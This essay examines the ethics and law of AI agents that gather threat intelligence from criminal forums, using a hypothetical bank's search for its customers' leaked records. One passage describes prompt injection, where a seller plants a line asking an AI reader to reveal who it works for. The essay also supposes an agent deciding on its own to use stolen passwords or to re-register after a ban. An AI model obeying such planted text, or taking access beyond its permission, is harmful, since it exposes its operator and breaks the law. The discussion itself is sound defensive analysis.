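# Research ethics for AI agents that collect intelligence from criminal sources

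## How intelligence is collected from criminal sources, and what agents change

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their targets, gathered so that others can defend themselves. Some of it comes from the forums, chat channels and markets where attackers plan computer crimes and sell what they have stolen. Universities, security firms, companies and police read these sources, and AI agents now do part of the work. These agents use a language model to choose their own next steps towards a goal, and they act through tools such as a browser.

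Human researchers who collect intelligence from criminal sources already work under ethical rules on consent, deception, harm to bystanders and stolen material. Those rules are based on the assumption that a person decides which page to open, which file to save and what to write to a stranger. An agent makes these decisions itself, and the person in charge may not see any of them until afterwards.

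### Forums, channels and markets

A criminal forum is an online discussion site or channel where members discuss or plan crimes. Its layout differs little from that of a forum about cars. *CrimeBB* (Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) describes boards sorted by topic, threads that one member opens and others answer, public profiles, and reputation systems that help pseudonymous traders decide whom to trust. Many members may be doing nothing illegal. *Crime VIP* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil) presents a copy of a Russian-English hacking forum with 52 boards. The board for "other topics" has the most posts over the forum's twenty years, though auctions have led since 2023.

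Anyone can register on an open forum, while closed forums admit people by invitation or for a substantial fee, which keeps out the merely curious. The big forums also provide services that let strangers trade. According to SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026), the forum XSS had more than 50,000 members, and police arrested a man who allegedly earned over €7 million as its escrow agent, the trusted third party in members' deals.

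A criminal market is a site, or a channel on a messaging app such as Telegram, where people sell stolen data, attack tools or illegal services. One recent example is OLVX, whose alleged operator, aged 20, faces charges in North Macedonia. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities charge alleged OLVX cybercrime marketplace operator in North Macedonia*, puts the market's sales since 2023 at more than $500,000. Sellers of stolen data increasingly negotiate and close deals on encrypted messengers, according to heise online's *Europol*, an account of the EU police agency's findings.

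Pastrana and colleagues found that forums mostly ran on the ordinary web, but the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data* (2020) places most of the forums that defenders use on the dark web, which can be reached only through Tor, a network that hides the locations of sites and their visitors. The two sources probably describe different forums.

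Police pressure keeps the sites moving, so defenders who want to keep watching them have to keep finding out where to look. Europol and police in 14 countries arrested 354 dark web vendors and buyers in an operation that ran from May 2025 to October 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). Yet XSS has reappeared, though its members trust it less. *IOCTA 2026*, Riehle's summary of Europol's April 2026 threat assessment, describes dark web markets as increasingly fragmented.

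Defenders monitor these places because attacks often show up there early. Sellers offer tools while they are still testing them, and Mischinger and colleagues point to research in which forum members shared knowledge before it reached published threat reports. Defenders also collect malware samples, methods in current use and the aliases of people behind attacks. According to the Department of Justice, some security firms search for their clients' customer records, because a sale can reveal a breach that nobody had noticed. This practice matters for banks in particular. In *Navigating the Shadows* (2024), Kühn, Wittorf and Reuter manually reviewed 65 dark web forums and 72 markets in 2022 and 2023, and found security-relevant material in 88% of the markets but only 53% of the forums.

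Collectors have different purposes. Universities study how crime works, security firms sell warnings to clients, companies protect themselves and police build cases. They also rely on one another. An unnamed company, for example, gave Mischinger and colleagues the account they used to enter the closed forum they studied. This matters for oversight because academics, unlike company security teams, normally answer to an ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people before it starts.

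### From crawlers to agents

The simplest collecting system is a crawler, a program that fetches pages by fixed rules without judging what to do next. One example is CrimeBot, which Pastrana and colleagues built at Cambridge. By 2018 it had gathered more than 48 million posts from a million accounts on four forums. People configured it for each forum and registered its accounts by hand where necessary. The researchers' ethics board exempted the collection from approval but required approval for the analysis. Pastrana and colleagues defend this split by arguing that collection concerns the forum as a computer system, while analysis concerns the people on it.

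A language model can then sort what a crawler has collected. *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of criminologists in Montréal and the security firm Flare, describes an early and now dated test. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, summarised more than 700 daily conversations from three forums and filled in a set of items on each, such as whether someone was selling access to a company's network. Two human coders checked the output and found an average accuracy of 96.23%, but the model missed 33 of the 102 conversations in which critical infrastructure was the target.

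Commercial services now sort material on a larger scale. *Bringing dark web intelligence into the AI era* (Wood and Alldridge, 2026) describes a Google service in which the model Gemini compares millions of dark web events a day with a profile of the customer. For example, if a broker offers access to a European retailer without naming it, the system can match the revenue, region and type of login portal to one of the customer's subsidiaries. The service was 98% accurate in Google's internal tests. If that rate holds for each event, it still makes 20,000 mistakes per million events. However, each mistake is a wrong label on a page that another program had already fetched, so someone may waste an afternoon on it or miss a warning.

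An agent that chooses where to go opens a page, judges the content against its goal, and uses that judgement to pick the next link, search or file. This helps when sites vanish and return under other names, which is the reason *Active dark web monitoring with Google Threat Intelligence and Agentic TI* (Sanchez Martine, 2026) gives for using an agent. The Cambridge exemption rested on separating collection from analysis, but such an agent has to analyse what people wrote to decide what to collect next. An ethics board can therefore hardly exempt the collection on the grounds that it only involves computer systems.

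Some agents also talk to people. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) presents DarkBot, which posts questions on live forums as a regular member would. DarkBot therefore influences what others post as well as recording it.

### A bank looks for its customers' records

The security team at a hypothetical retail bank suspects a leak because several customers have had calls from fraudsters who knew their account numbers. The team builds an agent on a language model from an outside supplier, the model provider. It gives the agent a browser that can reach the dark web, an account on one open forum, a folder for saved files, and a one-sentence goal, "Find out whether our customers' records are for sale."

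The bank is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and sets its goal. The software would also let the agent register new accounts, send messages and pay in cryptocurrency, but the team has left those functions off for now. The agent works through the night, and an analyst reads its report in the morning.

### The Menlo principles

The framework in *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) is the natural starting point for the ethics of such a search. A working group from universities, research institutes, law and government wrote the report with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The report is guidance and does not necessarily represent the department's official position. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American statement on research with human subjects, and adds a fourth for research on information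 technology.

- Respect for persons: a collector should treat people as able to decide for themselves, seek their informed consent, and consider those whom the work affects even though nobody is studying them.
- Beneficence: a collector should do no harm, and should systematically weigh the probable harms of the work against its probable benefits.
- Justice: a collector should choose whom to study for reasons that belong to the question, and should not put the burden on a group because it is easy to reach.
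- Respect for law and public interest: a collector should find out which laws apply, be open about methods and results, and answer for the consequences.

The framework covers more than many technical researchers expect, because it applies to any activity that could harm people, whether or not they count as research subjects. The bank's agent is therefore not exempt just because it only reads web pages. The bank's customers are what the working group calls "human non-subjects". They are victims of a crime who benefit if the agent finds their records, but they may be harmed again if it handles those records carelessly.

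Consent is harder, because the bank cannot ask forum members for permission to watch them without ending the observation. *The Menlo Report* allows an ethics board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk to subjects is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. The working group expects requests for waivers to be relatively common in research on crime, but the bank has no board to grant one. The principles also conflict here, because openness about methods is hard to reconcile with collecting in secret. Pastrana and colleagues consider secrecy necessary, since members behave differently when they know that someone is recording them.

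### The Justice Department's guidance

An American bank has one document on the law that addresses almost exactly its situation. The Justice Department's Cybersecurity Unit released this guidance on 27 February 2020, according to *Justice Department Issues Guidance on Online Intelligence Gathering for Cybersecurity* (2020), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. The unit wrote it to answer questions from private organisations. The guidance works through scenarios, from silently reading a forum to posting questions, trading information with members and buying back stolen data. It opens with two general rules: don't become a perpetrator, and don't become a victim.

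The Department of Justice guidance does not have the force of law and confers no rights on anyone who follows it. It covers only federal criminal law, not civil liability, state law, regulation or the law of other countries. It is addressed to private actors, and government agencies are told to consult their own counsel. It also excludes forums that trade in illegal drugs or child-abuse material. The analysis would be quite different for child-abuse material, because intentionally accessing it is itself a crime. The Department assumes throughout that the collector is within US jurisdiction and has no criminal intent, so a German bank could use the reasoning but could not rely on the conclusions.

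Version 1.0 of the guidance appears to be the only one. The web page of the Department of Justice's Cybersecurity Unit lists it with no sign of a revision. American operators are therefore sending out agents under advice about human "practitioners", "personnel" and "employees".

### What changes with an agent

Scale is the most obvious change but perhaps the least new, since CrimeBot had 48 million posts before agents were involved. The number of judgements to check has grown. Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues needed two people to check about 700 conversations, and nobody can check millions a day that way. *The Menlo Report* already treats speed and reach as sources of harm in their own right, because a researcher who can easily reach many people can also easily harm them. In some places, though, an agent will be no faster than a crawler because it will face the same bans. Mischinger and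 colleagues took five years to copy 1.3 million posts because they had one account and had to browse at a human pace to avoid being banned.

A deeper problem is that agents make choices nobody reviewed beforehand. The Justice Department says that "minor changes in facts can substantially alter the legal analysis", and an agent changes the facts with every step it takes. Suppose the bank's agent finds a post containing another member's username and password, which would open a restricted board. Entering a forum with credentials issued by its operators is the safest course legally, while using stolen ones could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. A crawler would use the stolen credentials only if a programmer had written it to do so. A human analyst might stop and call the legal department, but an agent decides within seconds, possibly overnight, and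 the analyst learns of the decision afterwards from the log.

The Justice Department advises organisations to draw up rules of engagement, which are written rules on what collectors may and may not do. The bank's rules could forbid using other people's passwords, but they would only help with the cases its lawyers thought of. An ethics board has the same difficulty, because it approves a plan before the work starts and the agent decides much of its plan while working.

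An agent may also mistake the text it collects for instructions. A crawler only stores a forum post, but an agent's language model takes in both the post and the bank's instructions as text, and may fail to keep them apart. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". Planting text to cause it is called prompt injection. The people who run criminal forums usually put up technical barriers against crawlers already, and could use planted instructions as another. A seller could also add a line to a post telling any AI reader to reply with the name of the organisation it works for. If the bank's agent could send messages and obeyed, the seller would learn which victim was looking and could raise the price. Human research has no close parallel, because an interviewee can lie to a researcher but cannot change the study's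 instructions partway through.

On its first night, the bank's agent finds a post offering the records of 40,000 customers of a retail bank. The seller does not name the bank but links to a free sample. The agent could most reliably identify the bank by opening the sample, which is stolen data.

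## Whether stolen data may be collected and used

The agent has found stolen data, because the post it read describes the file and links to it. Following the link would also copy the data, since a browser has to fetch a file before anyone can look inside. The agent could then analyse the contents, and the bank could later publish what it learned. An objection to one of these acts may not apply to the others.

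The law can also treat collecting stolen data differently from using it. In the ETH News interview *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*, the bioethicist Marcello Ienca says that scientists may generally analyse hacked data that others have posted publicly. It is less clear whether they may download it to their own computers, because some countries could treat that as possessing stolen property. He knew of no scientist who had faced charges for it.

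Merely finding stolen data rarely harms anyone. Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* that images of child abuse are an exception, because every viewing counts as further abuse of the victim. They also compare two services that used leaked databases but released different information. LeakedSource sold password hashes, and sometimes the cracked passwords, to anyone, and police arrested its operators. (A hash is a fixed-length code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but hard to turn back into that text.) Have I Been Pwned tells people whether their email address appears in a leak, never gives out passwords, and shows personal details only to someone who controls the address.

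### The argument for use

People who use stolen data often argue that it is already public, that they did not steal it, and that defenders need it.

The first premise is the weakest. Boustead and Herr, in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, cite a 2012 panel of experts who held that private data remains private after a thief puts it on a public website. A more careful version is that the harm has already happened and research adds none. Thomas and colleagues accept this only if the researchers identify nobody and, where necessary, store the data securely, since a new copy can also leak. The premise hardly applies in the bank's case, because although anyone with a forum account can see the sample, the seller is keeping the rest of the 40,000 records for buyers.

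The second premise is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, agree that such studies are lawful at first sight because the researchers had no part in the hack, but argue that research integrity requires more than obeying the law. Someone who took no part in a theft may still reward the thief. When hackers published the whole database of the crowdfunding site Patreon in 2015, the researchers Poor and Davidson decided not to use it, partly because doing so might legitimise the crime. Downloading a free sample rewards a seller much less than paying for the full set, but it may still show the seller that there is interest.

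The strongest of the three premises is that defenders need the data, but anyone relying on it has to show the need for each dataset. Password research can show this need. Attackers already build cracking tools from leaked passwords, so administrators who want to resist those tools have to know what the tools contain. The need was weaker for the stolen Patreon data. Poor and Davidson could get what they needed by collecting the site's public pages, and wrote that "we want this data but we don't need it". Thomas and colleagues give another example of weak need, a scan of the whole internet that an anonymous person made in 2012 by hijacking 420,000 badly protected devices. Researchers could have run a better scan legally.

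Even when there is a real need for the data, the people in the file have not consented to its collection or use. Asking them may do harm, because some will not know that their data was stolen. The bank is in an unusually good position because its own customers would probably want it to look, but it cannot assume the same of strangers whose records are in the same file.

Stolen data may also be inaccurate. Boustead and Herr warn that thieves may invent records, alter them or release only some of them, and they regard research on badly biased data as unethical in itself. Sellers also recycle old leaks, according to Sanchez Martine. These problems are a reason for a historian to leave the data alone, but the bank has reason to examine the sample because it wants to know whether the file is genuine.

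### The comparison with medical experiments

Ienca and Vayena draw on an older debate about the results of Nazi experiments on prisoners to discuss hacked data. In both cases, researchers who later use the data had no part in the crime that produced it. Boustead and Herr report the main positions in the older debate. Post called any use of the results a "grave profanity under all circumstances", while Steinberg would allow it in limited cases where it is necessary to preserve life. In Halpin's survey of physicians, medical scientists and bioethicists, most were willing to use data from unethical experiments if the methods were scientifically valid and the data were needed to preserve life.

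The comparison with the Nazi doctors' results supports the conclusions that not having committed the crime isn't enough to justify using hacked data, and that a grave need counts for more than curiosity. But the comparison fails on how the data were created. The Nazi doctors produced their results by hurting people, so anyone who uses the results gains from the injury. The bank's records existed lawfully before the theft, and the thief only moved them. By looking at the sample, the bank gains only the knowledge that the records were stolen.

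The timing also differs, because it is too late to protect the prisoners, but a customer whose account number is for sale may still lose money. Copying the data carelessly could add to that harm, and so could refusing to look at it. The thieves are also still in business and can respond to demand, so the worry about rewarding them is stronger than it is for experiments that ended in 1945. Finally, the search is meant to help the victims of the bank's leak, which would not be true of a criminologist's study of fraud using the same file.

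### What researchers say about their own use

Thomas and colleagues at Cambridge, some of whom also built CrimeBot, examined how researchers had justified such work. They drew up a list of ethical and legal issues from existing guidance, including *The Menlo Report*, and checked published studies against it. The studies used malware, password dumps, hacked databases, classified documents and financial leaks. For each study, they recorded which harms, safeguards and benefits the researchers mentioned, how the researchers justified using the data, and whether an ethics board was involved.

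By the group's count, 12 of 28 papers had an ethics section and 24 did not mention an ethics board. Two had board approval because the researchers had also run surveys or other studies with people, not because of the stolen data. The other two had exemptions on the grounds that the work involved no human subjects or no identifying information, although the data included internet addresses and probably email addresses. Thomas was an author of one of the exempted papers.

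Researchers wrote about benefits more readily than about harms, and many left out both. Some justified their work by saying that others had already published on the same data. Thomas and colleagues reject this argument because publication does not show that the earlier study was ethical, let alone that a different study would be. Only four papers discussed sharing the data under controls. Some researchers had re-released leaked forum databases that contained private information.

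These figures probably make the field in 2017 look better than it was, since the group picked papers for the count because they discussed ethics. But a paper that does not mention a board may still have been reviewed by one. The work has had some influence on practice. The University of Wolverhampton's *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin* summarises it as guidance for researchers.

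### Conditions for an exception

Ienca and Vayena start from a presumption against use. Research with hacked data counts as unethical unless a formal review finds that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, an account from Ienca's university. The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021) sets out their six conditions:

- Uniqueness: the researchers could not have collected the data by conventional methods.
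- Risk and benefit: the work has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms.
- Consent: identifiable people have given explicit, informed consent or, where that is impossible, the risk is minimal and the benefit obvious.
- Traceability: the researchers keep a record of how and where they obtained the data.
- Privacy: they say what they have done to protect the people in it.
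- Review: an ethics board or similar body has assessed the project.

Boustead and Herr start instead with how the data became public. They write for American ethics boards, whose federal rules exempt research on publicly available records. It is unclear whether leaked records qualify, and Boustead and Herr advise boards to be "extraordinarily hesitant" to treat identifiable private data as public just because it has leaked. They largely agree with Ienca and Vayena on consent, transparency and the balance of harm and benefit, but they put much more emphasis on accuracy and add a concern about fairness. People who cannot avoid services with poor security have their data stolen more often, so research on leaks burdens them more.

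Uniqueness is the most useful condition for the bank because it requires the bank to state exactly what information it lacks. The bank already has its customers' names and account numbers, but it doesn't know whether the sample contains them. A method that establishes this without revealing the rest of the sample would meet the condition better than reading it.

### Hacked data on the far right

Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, describe how an Australian university approved a doctoral project on two hacked datasets. One came from Iron March, a neo-fascist discussion board whose entire database, including more than 1,500 user accounts, appeared online in 2019. The other came from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and contained over 40 million posts. The project looks for online behaviour that precedes offline violence. The team worked through each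 of Ienca and Vayena's six conditions.

The researchers argued that the Iron March data was unique because members had written without worrying about observers, and no later site would yield a comparable record. Gab now blocks automated collection, and the hacked set includes private posts as well as public ones. The university's ethics board agreed to waive the consent requirement. Asking permission would have meant identifying thousands of people behind pseudonyms. Some may have since left the movement and could suffer from the reminder, and others might have targeted the researchers.

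To protect privacy, the team committed to replacing usernames with codes before analysis, studying patterns instead of individuals, and not quoting posts. They admit this protection is imperfect, because the original databases are still online and anyone could match a phrase to its author. They would not promise confidentiality in every case, and would give the police evidence of a threat to public safety.

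The case shows that a board can approve the use of stolen data after applying the six conditions, though similar reasoning led Poor and Davidson to refuse to use the Patreon data. It is also only one case, reported by the people who wanted the approval. The bank could copy little of the procedure. The Australian team knew which two datasets it wanted and could discuss them with the board's chair before applying, whereas the bank's agent finds a file at night that nobody had heard of the day before. The bank also cannot promise to look only at patterns, because it wants to know about particular customers.

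### An agent that checks the samples

Google has already demonstrated a search very similar to the bank's. In April 2026, Sanchez Martine described the company's agentic dark web tool, which was then in beta. One case begins with a request, in the name of someone at Banco Santander, to find out whether anyone is taking Santander's information. The agent returned a list of sellers and groups, then searched samples of the data they had posted for account strings such as IBANs, the standard international form of a bank account number.

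The agent reported matches in several leaks. One came from a government-related source, and another came from a breach at the energy company Eni Plenitude and included companies' account numbers. In a third leak, the identifiers were valid, but the agent noticed that the data was categorised inconsistently. The session ended with a list of questions for human investigators, such as whether some exposed source code contained working passwords.

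This could save an analyst hours, and checking samples is sensible when sellers bluff. But the evidence is a vendor's demonstration with no error rate. Sanchez Martine describes some accounts as confirmed but doesn't mention comparing them with the bank's own customer list. An IBAN contains a bank code and two check digits calculated from the rest, so software can tell whether a string has the right form for Santander, but a forger can produce thousands of strings in that form.

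Leaks from a government body and an energy company also contain records of many people who have never banked with Santander. An agent that reads the samples to find the bank's customers reads these records too, and Sanchez Martine does not discuss what happens to them.

### Where the copies go

Suppose the bank's agent opens its sample, and one row holds the name, phone number and IBAN of a woman who banks elsewhere. The browser saves the file to the agent's folder. The row then enters the context, the text that the language model reads at each step, which is sent to the model provider's computers. Many agents send the whole context again at every step, so the provider may receive the row thirty times before morning. The agent's action log may keep what each tool returned. If the agent has a long-term memory, it may store a summary there for the next search, and its report may quote the row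 as an example.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to each of these copies. It requires data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. It also requires a legal basis even when the data is publicly accessible, as the French data protection authority (CNIL) stresses in *Réutilisateurs de données publiées sur Internet* (2024). A bank would probably rely on its legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests and rights of the people in the file.

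CNIL's non-binding advice to researchers is stricter. They should check that a dataset does not manifestly come from a crime, and CNIL gives hacked data bought on the dark web as an example of one that does. The advice is meant for researchers who want to reuse a dataset in a study. Taken literally, it would also rule out the bank's search for stolen data, but the bank only wants to know whether its customers are in a dataset. That purpose justifies checking for customers and very little else.

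CNIL tells those who collect data automatically to set precise criteria beforehand and to delete irrelevant data as soon as they identify it. A crawler can do this, but an agent has to read a row to recognise that it is irrelevant, and by then the model provider has received it too. Deleting the file from the folder does not remove the provider's copy, so the bank has to filter the data before it reaches the model.

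The bank is the controller under the GDPR because it decides why and how to use the data, and it remains responsible even when it uses someone else's software. The model provider would normally be a processor, which may handle the data only under a contract and on the bank's documented instructions. The main point to settle in that contract is how data is stored. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that a language model's logs can hold prompts from many different tasks, including data on people unconnected to any of them. The risk grows when an outside company runs the model.

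AEPD treats the agent's own logs as both a safeguard and a danger, because auditors need them but they would also be valuable to a thief. The bank can keep most of the benefit without the danger by logging where the file was, when the agent found it and what happened to it, but none of its contents. Such a log would also satisfy Ienca and Vayena's traceability condition. For the agent's memory, AEPD's measures include separate compartments, strict retention periods and switching storage off. The bank's agent needs to remember only that it has dealt with this sample.

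The woman in the file may also ask the bank what data it holds about her and have it erased. AEPD wants operators to design for such requests from the start, and the bank could hardly meet hers if the agent had worked her details into a summary. CNIL adds that collectors must assess the impact on people before they begin if the risk is likely to be high, as it often is with automated collection. The bank's team should therefore have made this assessment before the agent's first night.

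### Three ways to handle the sample

If the sample has 200 rows, the bank learns the most when the agent reads all of them. Column names may show which internal system the data came from, and the latest entries may show when the thief took it. But every row the agent reads goes to the model provider, and if the file belongs to another bank, the agent has copied a competitor's customer data. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar case from 2010, when a group found that an AT&T web service revealed the email addresses of iPad owners. The group collected 114,000 addresses, far more than they needed to prove the flaw. Reading the whole file would likewise go beyond the bank's purpose if a narrower check can answer the question.

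A bank can use hashed identifiers to check whether a sample of stolen data includes its customers' account numbers, without the agent seeing the data. The bank first hashes every customer's account number and gives the list to a small program on a separate, isolated machine. When the agent finds a sample, it passes the link to the program without opening it. The program downloads the file, hashes anything that looks like an account number in the same way, and compares the results with the list. It then deletes the file and tells the agent only how many rows there were and how many matched. Password researchers have used a similar precaution, working with hashed email addresses instead of the real ones.

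Ordinary hashes would protect the customer list poorly, because anyone who stole it could recover the account numbers. Once the bank is known, only the ten digits of a German account number are left to guess, and a computer that tries a billion numbers a second can test all ten billion in ten seconds. The bank should therefore use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, and keep the key away from the agent. Even then, the hashes remain personal data under the GDPR, because the bank can link them to its customers.

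A match is stronger evidence that a sample is genuine than a correct format is. If the bank has two million accounts among the ten billion possible numbers, an invented number matches by chance once in 5,000 attempts, so 200 invented rows would produce 0.04 matches on average. A forger who knew which ranges of numbers the bank uses could produce many more matches, so the program should also compare a second field, such as the surname. The program will still miss samples that contain only names and phone numbers, and it cannot tell a fresh theft from an old one. It also copies the data, if only for a few seconds, so the legal question about downloading remains.

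The most cautious course is for the agent to record only the address, the time, the seller's alias and what the seller claims to have, without opening the link. That would be enough to warn the bank if the post named it, but this post does not. The link may stop working by morning, and fraudsters are already phoning customers.

Matching is the best of these options for the first night, with a bare record as the fallback for files the program cannot handle. A person can decide the next day whether anyone needs to read more, and can limit the reading to rows that matched. The program can keep the internal customer numbers for those rows inside the bank, which will need them to warn those customers.

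In the bank's case, 183 of the 200 rows match on both account number and surname, so the records of at least some customers are for sale. The sample cannot show whether the seller has the other 39,800 records or how the data left the bank.

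## Where passive observation ends

The easiest way for the bank to learn about the remaining records is to leave the agent on the forum to read what the seller and buyers write. This is passive observation, which means collecting what others have posted without communicating with them or changing what they do. Lawyers and ethics boards ask much less of passive observers than of participants, so operators have a reason to call their work passive whenever they can.

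### Three tests

There are three tests for whether observation is passive. A project passes the communication test if the collector sends nothing to the people on the site, the influence test if the collector doesn't change what those people do, and the access test if the collector got in by means that the site allows. Someone who reads a public board for an afternoon passes all three, but projects often pass one test and fail another.

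A person who reads a forum's database through a security flaw does not communicate with the members and, if nobody notices, does not affect the forum, so only the access test identifies the intrusion. The reverse can happen when a researcher announces the work. *Ethics in Cryptomarket Research* (Martin and Christin, 2016) mentions that the researcher Munksgaard told the operators of drug markets about plans to measure their sites. This was communication and may have influenced the operators, but it made the access more open than it would have been with a secret crawl.

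A crawler can also affect people it never contacts. Volunteers run the machines that carry Tor traffic, and people who need to avoid censorship depend on them. Martin and Christin report that some markets have more than 300,000 pages and that copying one of these over Tor can take up to five days. Christin offset the load of crawling by adding fast machines to the network. Kühn and colleagues warn that too many requests can overwhelm a site, which amounts to an accidental attack.

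The closed forum that Mischinger and colleagues copied is a harder case. They read silently, so the project does well on communication and influence. But they used a borrowed account, which the forum's gatekeepers had approved for someone else.

Observation is passive if the observer neither communicates with anyone at the source nor influences what happens there. Whether the observer may be there at all is better treated as a separate question, because staying silent does not excuse unauthorized access.

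### What American law allows a silent reader

The Department of Justice calls its mildest scenario "lurking". A practitioner who reads and collects openly posted messages without communicating with anyone on the forum runs "practically no risk of federal criminal liability". Using an invented name does not change this, as long as the practitioner does not use it to commit fraud or another crime.

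The Department makes exceptions for stolen credentials, exploits and the identities of real people. Reading a server through a security flaw could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Secretly installing a program on the server to capture members' messages could also violate the Wiretap Act, and it could expose innocent people whose websites share the server. Impersonating a federal officer is a crime in itself, and some states let victims of online impersonation sue. An agent could accidentally use a real person's identity when a registration form asks for a name, since it may have just read hundreds of real names.

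The law is less clear when a site's rules bar a reader who can still open its pages. The Department cites two cases that suggest different answers, both from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2019), the court sided with a company that had copied public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), a pilot had barred his employer's managers from his password-protected website, which criticised the company. A vice president got in using logins lent by two other pilots. The court remarked that a site's restrictions could affect whether access was lawful, although its decision did not depend on the point. Mischinger and colleagues worked in Spain, outside the court's jurisdiction, but their use of a borrowed account resembles the vice president's.

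The law has changed since the Department wrote. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *hiQ* in light of *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 2022. According to the National Law Review's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the court now finds a violation when someone "circumvents a computer's generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", such as a password requirement. Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again* describes this as a test of whether the gates are up or down, so breaking a site's terms of use is not a violation by itself. It also notes that the ruling concerned pages that anyone can see without an account. The bank's agent reads from inside an account, so its best argument is that the forum issued the login.

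That argument weakens if the forum bans the account. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform may revoke a company's access even when users have shared their passwords with that company, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised. An agent that registers again under a new name after a ban would be ignoring much the same message, although a ban is not a lawyer's letter. A criminal forum's administrator is unlikely to go to court over it, but a prosecutor would not need the administrator to do so.

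The most recent ruling concerns AI agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because the assistant in its browser logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them at their request. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court granted Amazon an injunction in March, on the grounds that Amazon had never authorised the access. The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore reasoned that it was the users who accessed Amazon's computers. Two weeks later, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026).

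The ruling helped Perplexity, but its reasoning works against an operator like the bank, which both runs the agent and uses it. If the agent logs in with a stolen password, the bank has accessed the forum. The bank could still argue that the statute punishes intentional access and that nobody at the bank intended the login. The Ninth Circuit did not have to consider that defence, because Perplexity's customers had asked for exactly what the assistant did.

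### Access law in Europe

An EU directive of 2013 similarly requires member states to punish people who intentionally access a computer system without right, at least where they breach a security measure and the case is not minor. Germany's criminal code punishes anyone who overcomes special protection to obtain data not meant for them. Posts that a forum shows to every registered member are presumably meant for all of them, so a German bank has a reasonable defence for reading them. Its defence would be much weaker if it got in using an invitation issued to someone else.

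British law is stricter as written. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers knowingly unauthorised access even where there was no security measure to get past, and Parliament passed it without a defence for security research. The government said in December 2025 that it was looking at adding one. Belgium and Portugal have gone further by exempting researchers from punishment under certain conditions.

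These exemptions would probably not help the bank, because they are for people who probe a system for flaws and report them so that someone can fix them. The bank is not looking for flaws in the forum, and would be very unlikely to report any it found to the forum's administrator.

### How the Cambridge researchers collected CrimeBB

CrimeBB is the collection of posts that CrimeBot gathered. People registered the accounts, solved the CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and logged in. CrimeBot then took over the session cookie, the token a site uses to recognise a browser that has already logged in.

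Pastrana and colleagues also made CrimeBot behave like a human reader. It waited longer on pages with more text, could keep hours that suited its connection's time zone, and moved from boards to threads to profiles as members do. It saved only text, because images might include child abuse, and skipped members who had never posted.

The disguise helps the project on the influence test but counts against the project on the access test, because the disguise is meant to defeat measures against crawlers. Pastrana and colleagues acknowledge that they may have to break a forum's terms and get round its technical barriers.

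The CrimeBB researchers say they could not get consent from forum members because members use pseudonyms, many accounts are closed, and a message to everyone would be spam. Asking the administrators instead could have affected the results. The group relies on the British Society of Criminology's statement on ethics, under which researchers may not need consent if the data is publicly accessible and they study collective behaviour without trying to identify members. Because someone could use the posts to identify their writers, the group shares CrimeBB only with academics who sign a legal agreement. The collection has since grown to more than 99 million posts from 34 forums (Wilson et al.).

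A later tool makes this kind of crawling easier to repeat. *THREAT/crawl*, by Campobasso and Allodi, describes a crawler built at Eindhoven University of Technology that a user can train on a new forum by clicking on examples of its buttons and posts. They tested it on seven live criminal forums. It works through Tor, takes breaks of varying length, and can handle sites that scramble their page code to confuse crawlers. Like CrimeBot, it does not communicate with forum members but deliberately gets round barriers.

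Campobasso and Allodi wanted the tool itself to enforce some ethical limits, so they required it to spare Tor's bandwidth and to leave out material that the user has excluded. A user can also have it open only threads with certain keywords, which would suit the bank better than CrimeBot's aim of copying everything. They also defend stealth on ethical grounds, because a researcher whose account gets banned may have to pay a forum's entry fee again, which gives criminals more money. They think the benefits to society generally outweigh the remaining risks, but leave the decision to the user and the ethics board.

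### Watching drug markets

Pastrana and colleagues draw partly on Martin and Christin, a criminologist and a computer scientist who study cryptomarkets. These are markets, mostly for drugs, whose users hide their identities with encryption. Martin and Christin regard a site as essentially public if it has many members, it is easy to join, and its users know that outsiders are watching. The large drug markets had tens or hundreds of thousands of accounts, and their users commonly assumed that police were reading. A small group that vets newcomers is probably private. Martin and Christin admit that the line between public and private is subjective.

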